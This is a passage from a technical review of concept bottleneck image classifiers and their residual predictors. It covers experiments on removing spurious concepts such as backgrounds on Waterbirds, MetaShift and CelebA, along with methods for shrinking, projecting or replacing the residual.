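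If the whole 0.089 fall in average accuracy over five classes came from one class, that class's accuracy would have dropped by about 45 points.

In the controlled test, neither edit had any effect, perhaps because the sparse classifier had put little or no weight on the spurious concept. In the user study, the three ways of choosing concepts all did about equally badly, even though the greedy search could use test accuracy. Pruning without rescaling would produce this result if the concept scores were all positive, since removing *any* positive weight would then lower the class's logit on every image. Both explanations are guesses, but they are easy to test on a trained model by checking the weight of the spurious concept and the signs of the scores.

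### Later tests of removing concepts

Several researchers have since tested concept removal on other bottlenecks, none of them with a PCBM-h residual. In the table, removal means deleting the chosen concepts without retraining. Datasets with known shortcuts are usually scored by worst-group accuracy. For example, Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most waterbirds in the training set appear on water. A model that relies on the background will do badly on the group of waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs in which gender is the misleading cue.

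| Model | Dataset and measure | Before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear bottleneck | MetaShift, all classes | 85.0% | 78.1% |
| Hoeffding bottleneck | MetaShift, all classes | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| PCBM with CLIP concepts | MetaShift, worst group | 84.5% | 73.9% |
| PCBM with CLIP concepts | Waterbirds, worst group | 25.8% | 13.9% |
| CHOQOLATE | Waterbirds, worst group | 46.5% | 68.3% |
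| CHOQOLATE | CelebA, worst group | 23.9% | 37.8% |

The first two rows come from Bénard and colleagues, who repeated six of the original MetaShift shifts with BRODEN concepts and about ten concepts per class. Their sparse linear model works much like a PCBM. When beds had appeared with cats in training, pruning the "cat" concept reduced the model's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero, while accuracy on every other class stayed the same or improved slightly. They conclude that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut.

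The drop may reflect a loss of balance between the classes as well as reliance on cats. Before pruning, the model recognised 78% of the beds in test photographs where the companion was a dog, so it could often recognise a bed without a cat present. The "cat" score may have been moderately high even in these photographs, and its weight may have given "bed" the boost it needed to outscore the other classes. Pruning removed that boost, and the researchers did not rescale the remaining weights.

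A similar fall in one class is also a plausible explanation for what went wrong in the reproduction. When one class dropped to zero, the model lost 14 points over all five classes, so a 9-point loss doesn't require widespread damage.

Bénard and colleagues' model applies a separate curve to each concept's score and combines the results, instead of multiplying each score by a fixed weight. It kept 82% accuracy on beds after the same pruning. They ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, with no shift between training and test images, by removing positive concepts that were clearly irrelevant to their classes, such as "fender" for "dog". The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1% when they removed 13 such concepts, and their model's fell from 96.2% to 95.1% when they removed five. A concept that seems irrelevant to a class can therefore carry useful evidence, so following the advice to remove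 whatever looks unrelated risks lowering accuracy.

On Waterbirds, deleting background concepts from their model made it predict "landbird" much more often. Accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 58% to 98%, but accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 89% to 36%. Retraining with only the bird concepts restored most of the balance. The results for their linear model are hard to believe. Without the background concepts, it supposedly got every bird right on its usual background and every bird wrong on the other, which would mean it sorted the images perfectly by background.

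*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a study closer to the original one, in which six users removed spurious concepts from a plain PCBM with a CLIP backbone. Worst-group accuracy fell on both datasets. Results varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of about 15 points after removal, so some users' edits may have raised accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5%.

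Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removal can fail. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the removed ones, or the model may have relied on the removed concepts so heavily that it can't classify well without them. They suspect the second reason applied here, because their PCBMs used only about 10 to 30 concepts and may have ignored useful ones in favour of the shortcut.

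The first reason can apply even when the user picks the right name. As Schmalwasser and colleagues showed, a direction learned from a separate set of images may not represent the named concept well in the task's photographs. If the BRODEN "dog" direction captures only some of the dogs in MetaShift, the classifier can detect the rest through "animal" or another related concept, and pruning "dog" will leave that concept's weight in place.

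Ordinary retraining doesn't solve the problem either. After the users removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest", Enouen and Galhotra retrained the PCBM on the same biased photographs, and it picked up "water" and "bamboo" instead. A PCBM-h can switch to other background cues without retraining, because its residual predictor has already learned from the same photographs and can use the whole embedding.

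Their own method rebalances the training data, then refits the linear layer. It scores every training image on the removed concepts and gives more weight to images whose labels are unusual for their scores, such as a waterbird on grass. It also blends pictures of the removed concepts into some of the other images. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 51.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 89.3% on MetaShift. Unlike pruning, it requires access to the training images.

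One newer model does improve without retraining. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, group CLIP concepts into eight intermediate units, then combine the units to score each class. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1 in each unit. To remove a concept, they delete its weight and all its interactions with other concepts, then rescale what remains. Removal raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA, although the results varied by 10 to 12 points between runs. It did about as well as training a new model without the spurious concepts.

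The edit by Kazmierczak and colleagues may have succeeded partly because of its rescaling, which resembles prune-and-normalise. None of the failed removals by Bénard and colleagues involved rescaling, and Enouen and Galhotra don't mention any. But rescaling alone can't explain the success, because Midavaine and colleagues found no benefit from prune-and-normalise either. Kazmierczak and colleagues also knew the spurious concepts from the way the datasets were built and removed all of them from every unit, a much more thorough edit than zeroing one weight for one class. All the evidence in their model passes through those units, so a concept can't affect the prediction any other way.

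In a PCBM-h, the residual can let the model keep using a shortcut after the developer has pruned it. It might also prevent a collapse like the linear model's drop from 78% to zero on beds, because its evidence for the class doesn't depend on the pruned weight. In the ten original MetaShift results, pruning alone never lowered the hybrid's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, compared with 4 for the PCBM. Those differences amount to one or two photographs, too few to show that the residual protects against bad edits.

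## How can the residual be kept small, or made to follow an edit?

The simplest way to keep the residual small is to strengthen the L2 penalty on its weights. A developer can also penalise changed predictions, edit the residual along with the concept weights, or replace it with something readable. All of these work with a frozen backbone, but most of the evidence comes from models other than PCBM-h.

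### Penalising the residual's weights

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report only one strength for the L2 penalty, 0.01, but trying others takes little compute. A developer can store the embeddings and concept logits once, refit the residual predictor at ten or twenty penalty strengths, and plot each hybrid's accuracy against its agreement with the PCBM. As the penalty increases, the hybrid moves from roughly the linear probe to the PCBM, possibly with shifted intercepts.

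The PCBM's own accuracy limits how good this curve can be. The hybrid can only correct a mistake by changing the prediction, so

hybrid accuracy ≤ PCBM accuracy + share of predictions changed.

With BRODEN concepts on CIFAR-100, the PCBM's accuracy is 52%, so a hybrid that must agree with it on 90% of predictions can't exceed 62%. With the CLIP-text bank, the PCBM reaches 60% and the limit rises to 70%, which is about the probe's accuracy. A better concept bank may therefore help more than any choice of penalty.

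An L2 penalty also doesn't account for how much each weight affects the logit. It penalises a weight of 0.1 equally whether the embedding dimension it multiplies typically varies by 10 or by 0.1, although the weight moves the logit by about 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The developer could instead penalise the variance of the residual's output, which for class *k* is *r*ₖᵀΣ*r*ₖ, where *r*ₖ holds the residual's weights for that class and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This penalty is 10,000 times as large for the first weight as for the second. Unlike the L2 penalty, it also gives the same result if all the embeddings are multiplied by ten.

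Some joint hybrids switch off the whole residual on random training batches, so that the classifier learns to predict without it. When Debot and Marra tried this on the celebrity photographs, SIS improved only as far as it could without hurting accuracy. The method makes even less sense for PCBM-h, because its concept weights can't change and the model therefore learns nothing from a batch without the residual. Dropping the residual from half the batches has the same effect, on average, as doubling the L2 penalty.

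### Penalising changed predictions

Debot and Marra propose a more direct penalty, which they call SIS regularisation. For each training example, with input *x*, concepts *c* and label *y*, they maximise

log *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) + α log *p*(*c* | *x*) − β DIV( *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*ȳ* | *c*, *x*) ).

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts. The third penalizes the distance between the normal prediction and *ȳ*, the prediction the model makes when its side-channel no longer depends on the input. DIV is any measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. SIS would be a poor training target because it changes only when a predicted class flips, so it provides no useful gradient.

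In a PCBM-h, the concept directions are fixed, so the developer would drop the second term and train only the residual predictor. The penalty would then mainly affect images with uncertain predictions, because a change in the logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. This suits a developer who cares about the model's decisions, but the residual can still inflate the model's confidence on images where the concept-based prediction is already confident.

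On the CelebA celebrity photographs, Debot and Marra predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from the remaining attributes. They trained each model with 13 penalty strengths between 0 and 5. Raising the penalty gave much higher SIS but lowered accuracy, though sometimes very little. The linear model from earlier lost only 0.19 points of accuracy.

Shrinking the residual would probably reduce accuracy more in PCBM-h than in a jointly trained model, because the concept weights there can grow as the side-channel shrinks. PCBM-h fits its concept weights under a sparsity penalty and then freezes them, so they cannot compensate for a smaller residual. The developer could let them adapt too, but removing the residual would then no longer be guaranteed to restore the original PCBM.

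### When the concepts suffice but the classifier doesn't

On MNIST-Addition, the digit task from earlier, the concepts determine the answer. With SIS regularisation, models that used a neural network on top of the concepts learned to add accurately without the side-channel, but linear models couldn't.

Debot and Marra explain this with the earlier example of a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A linear classifier with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and intercept *b* would have to satisfy four conditions:

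- neither concept present: *b* < 0
- both present: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0
- only the first present: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- only the second present: *w*₂ + *b* > 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0, and adding the last two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. These can't both be true, so the side-channel has to supply the missing combinations. No penalty on the residual can fix this, because the accuracy depends on the residual.

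A better remedy is to add the missing combination of concepts to the readable part. If the developer adds a third concept, "both present", with a weight of −2, and sets the other two weights to 1 and the intercept to −0.5, the logit has the right sign in all four cases. A small decision tree would also work. Debot and Marra did something similar with a model that applies logical rules to concepts. It failed on the digit task with the rules it learned itself, but was almost perfect on both accuracy and SIS with rules taken from decision trees.

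The digit result may understate what PCBMs can do, though. The linear model in that experiment had a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. To detect a sum of 9, it had to accept 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 but reject 4 + 4 and 5 + 5, which leads to the same contradiction as XOR. A PCBM instead picks the class with the highest logit. If the logit for sum *s* is 2*s*(*i* + *j*) − *s*², where *i* and *j* are the digits, the correct sum always has the highest logit. For 3 + 4, the logits for 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48. These logits are linear in the digit concepts, so a PCBM with accurate digit scores could add without a residual. The contradiction remains for XOR because it has only two classes, and comparing two linear logits is the same as checking the sign of their difference, which is also linear.

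### Editing the residual along with the concepts

A small residual can still undo part of a weight edit. The developer can deal with this by applying the edit to the residual as well. Suppose the edit prunes "dog" from "table", *c* is the dog vector, and *r* is the residual's weight vector for "table". Projecting the dog direction out of the residual gives

*r*′ = *r* − (⟨*r*, *c*⟩ / ‖*c*‖²) *c*.

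The new weights are perpendicular to *c*, so moving an embedding in the dog direction no longer changes the residual's output. The edit needs no images and no retraining. In the earlier dog-and-table example, this step made the hybrid score both tables equally.

The concepts in that example were perpendicular, but those in real banks rarely are. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "animal" is (0.96, 0.28), the weight of "animal" for "table" is 0.5, and the residual is (0.7, 0.1). Projection changes the residual to (0, 0.1), but "animal" still contributes 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 in the dog direction. The developer can cancel this by changing the residual to (−0.48, 0.1). The "table" score then no longer changes with movement in the dog direction, but the residual now offsets part of the displayed weight of "animal", so the chart overstates how much "animal" matters.

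The projection also works less well when the concept vector is inaccurate. If the true dog direction and the estimated one have a cosine similarity of 0.8, projection removes 0.8² = 64% of the residual's response to dogs and leaves 36%. At a similarity of 0.6, it leaves 64%.

Even a perfect dog vector leaves behind anything that merely tends to accompany dogs. Suppose the embedding has one number for "dog" and one for "grass", each with variance 1, and their correlation in the training photographs is 0.6. A residual of (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5) after projection. Its output is now half the grass score, which still has a correlation of 0.6 with the dog score. The developer can remove the correlation by subtracting a different multiple of the same vector:

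*r*″ = *r* − (*r*ᵀΣ*c* / *c*ᵀΣ*c*) *c*.

In the example, this gives (−0.3, 0.5), whose output is uncorrelated with the dog score. But a dog now lowers the score for "table", which introduces a new error in photographs where dogs and grass no longer go together. Developers usually make the edit because they expect the training correlation not to hold later, so plain projection seems safer. A developer who also wants to remove "grass" can do that in a separate edit.

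If the developer edits only the "table" weights, the scores for other classes can still depend on the dog. To prevent this, the developer can project *c* out of every row of the residual, which is equivalent to deleting the dog direction from the residual's input embedding. This would be a bad idea if some classes are dog breeds.

The developer can also keep the residual from using any concept direction by fitting it on (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*z* instead of the embedding *z*. The effective concept weights then equal the displayed ones exactly, and pruning a concept removes its whole effective weight. But the residual can no longer correct concept weights that the sparsity penalty has made too small, and it has less of the embedding to use as the bank grows. If the bank spans the whole embedding space, the residual's input is zero and the hybrid is a PCBM with new intercepts.

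*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment that removed a shortcut from the embedding itself. A network trained on Waterbirds recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land. The researchers fine-tuned it with extra layers that remove background information from its features, then built new readable models on the result. These models recognised about 90% of waterbirds on either background, and the new embedding no longer predicted the background concepts reliably. This repair reaches every path through the model. However, it needs training images with known backgrounds and changes the backbone, so it isn't available to someone who has to keep the backbone frozen. Projection is a crude linear substitute, and this experiment doesn't show how well it works.

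Methods that update the residual after a concept correction don't help with weight edits. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* computes the change in the residual from the change in a concept's value. A weight edit doesn't change any concept values, so the residual isn't updated.

### Turning the residual into named concepts

Res-CBM, the model by Shang and colleagues, starts with an unnamed residual and replaces it one piece at a time. It uses two banks of CLIP text concepts. The base bank is the one the classifier starts with, and a larger candidate bank holds nouns and adjectives from descriptions of everyday scenes. The method then works as follows:

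1. Add a few randomly initialised vectors to the model and train them, with their own linear classifier, to supply what the base concepts miss.
2. Remove one of these vectors. Put in its place a new vector that starts at the average of the base concepts, plus some noise.
3. Train the new vector to improve the concept classifier while staying close to the five most similar candidate concepts.
4. Repeat until no unnamed vectors remain.

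Limiting the number of unnamed vectors doesn't always restrict the residual. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a full linear residual never needs more than ten directions, and Res-CBM uses ten vectors. Apart from some rescaling of the scores, Res-CBM's unnamed residual can therefore do anything that PCBM-h's can. The limit is much tighter on CIFAR-100, where Res-CBM uses 15 vectors and a full residual could use 100.

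The final model was slightly more accurate than PCBM-h on both datasets. The next table shows its percent accuracy on harder tasks, before and after Shang and colleagues added 30 concepts for each task. The first five tasks come from LAD, a collection of photographs with labelled attributes, and the last is CUB.

| Task | Starting concepts | Before | After | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 229 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
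| Electronics | 204 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Fruit | 197 | 43.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| Hairstyles | 162 | 14.3 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| Vehicles | 242 | 75.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 177 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 72.1 |

On average, the new concepts close 63% of the gap to the probe, but only 21% on birds. Shang and colleagues say that building a suitable candidate bank for fine-grained tasks remains difficult. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since each round keeps adjusting the weights of the old concepts. In a later comparison by Gong and colleagues with a larger CLIP backbone, Res-CBM averaged 83.4% over 11 datasets, four points below the probe. It was 7.5 points below the probe on HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset.

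A vector may not measure the concept it is named after. One of the new concepts, "nectar", helped the model tell honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is hardly visible in a photograph, so the score may be responding to flowers, which would make it a background shortcut. The name is also only approximate if the developer keeps the learned vector instead of using the word's own embedding.

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) presents CONDA, which adds a similar residual to a frozen backbone after deployment, when the new images differ from the training images and have no labels. CONDA takes provisional labels from CLIP's class matching or from a linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the concept vectors, then the concept weights, and finally trains a few extra vectors whose output it adds to the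 logits.

With a PCBM, this raised average accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 93.7% on MetaShift. Little of the gain came from the residual, since adjusting the concept weights alone did about as well as the full method, or better, on both datasets. The results are also close to those of CLIP's class matching (61.1% and 94.7%), which supplied the labels, so the PCBM may mostly have learned to copy them.

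On Waterbirds, Choi and colleagues used five residual vectors, and an automatic labelling step matched three of them to "feathers", "wings" and "beak". This is encouraging because the original bank had no concepts for birds. But the task has only two classes, so the five vectors affect the prediction only through a single combined direction. Many other sets of five would give the same predictions, and the choice among them depends on the penalties.

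One of those penalties is meant to stop the new vectors from overlapping with existing concepts, but it uses the plain cosine, which can be negative. A vector that points directly away from "water" gets a lower penalty than one perpendicular to it, even though it carries the same information as "water". Squaring the cosine would fix this. Adaptation didn't remove the background shortcut. Land concepts began to count towards "waterbird" because waterbirds usually appeared on land in the new images.

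### Decomposing the embedding so that less is left over

PCBM-ReD tries to choose concepts that leave little information for a residual to add. Gong and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few recurring features. For each feature, a vision-language model describes the 20 images that activate it most, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them from 1 to 10. A greedy search over the concepts that score above 6 then picks the ones whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings, and skips any concept that is a combination of those already chosen.

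To score an image, the method writes its embedding as

*z* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*c*ₘ + ε.

It adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that best matches what remains, then discards the leftover ε. The coefficients *w* are the concept scores. A linear classifier reads the reconstructed embedding, so a concept's weight for a class is the dot product of the concept vector and the class's weight vector.

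This model nearly matches the probe's accuracy without a residual, but its explanations are very long for a model described as "sparse". Gong and colleagues search for the best number of nonzero scores per image, starting at 650. The larger CLIP backbone's shared space for images and text has 768 dimensions, so 768 independent concepts would reconstruct every embedding exactly, and the model would be a linear probe in different coordinates. With 650 or more it is close to that, so its accuracy is little evidence about the concepts. Results with smaller banks are better evidence, and there accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB almost levelled off at 300 concepts and was still reasonable at 50.

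Volunteers generally rated the explanations above LaBo's, though not for food. They saw only the top few concepts for images the model had classified correctly, so the ratings don't cover the hundreds of smaller contributions.

In this model, deleting a concept from the bank is different from setting its weight to zero. Take the "dog" and "animal" vectors from before and an image with the embedding (1, 0). The decomposition gives "dog" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0. If the developer deletes "dog" and decomposes the image again, "animal" gets a score of 0.96, and the reconstruction recovers 92% of the dog component. The developer should therefore keep the original scores and change only the weight.

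Discarding the leftover lowers accuracy substantially when the concepts reconstruct the embedding poorly. Madsen and colleagues tried it in a language model that learns its concepts during training. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 when they kept the leftover. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over chance.

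### Routing inputs instead of adding logits

Ghosh and colleagues send each input down a single path instead of summing the outputs of two predictors. A small network, the selector, uses the concept scores to determine whether a readable "expert" should classify the image. The expert expresses its prediction as a logical rule, such as "regression structures and a blue-whitish veil mean malignant". A residual network on the same fixed embedding learns to classify the remaining images. The method then trains another selector and expert on those images, and repeats until the experts cover at least 90% of the data or the residual's accuracy drops below 70%. The final models have three to six experts.

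The table compares this with PCBM-h on the same backbones. The last three rows give AUC, and the others give accuracy. "Routed" includes the images that go to the residual.

| Task | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h | Routed | Share sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 90% |
| CUB, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 95% |
| AwA2, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 91% |
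| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 94% |
| HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 90% |
| ISIC | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Fluid around the lungs (chest X-rays) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 98% |

PCBM-h scores higher everywhere except on ISIC, where its standard error is 0.056, but the difference is usually only a point. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to PCBM-h's residual correcting the concept model's mistakes on all images, while theirs handles only the images the experts decline. Those images are hard. On CUB with the ResNet, the experts' accuracy on the images they accept is 0.86, which means the residual gets only about two thirds of the rest right.

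Accuracy falls slightly, but the images divide clearly into two groups. For at least 90% of them, no unreadable term contributes to the logits. The rest get no concept explanation, whereas PCBM-h offers a partial one for every image. But the selector is also an unreadable network. If a developer removes "dog" from an expert's rule, the selector can still use the dog score to decide which expert gets the image, so a complete edit would have to cover the selector too.

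### Choosing an option

A developer who wants the displayed concept weights to account for most decisions would naturally start with a richer concept bank, then penalise the residual more strongly. The penalty curve takes a few minutes to compute and shows how much the remaining disagreement adds to accuracy. SIS regularisation is worth the extra work if the developer cares more about predicted classes than probabilities. If the curve stays poor even with good concepts, the readable classifier may need to use combinations of concepts.

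Removing a known shortcut requires projection, because a smaller residual can still contain the shortcut. The developer can then check the edit by comparing logits on images with and without the shortcut cue.

Res-CBM and PCBM-ReD suit everyday photographs and let a person name all the evidence, at least approximately. Both lose more accuracy on skin lesions, where general-purpose vocabularies are weakest. Of these methods, only routing identifies the cases the model can't explain, which is useful in a clinic because a dermatologist can examine those cases directly.
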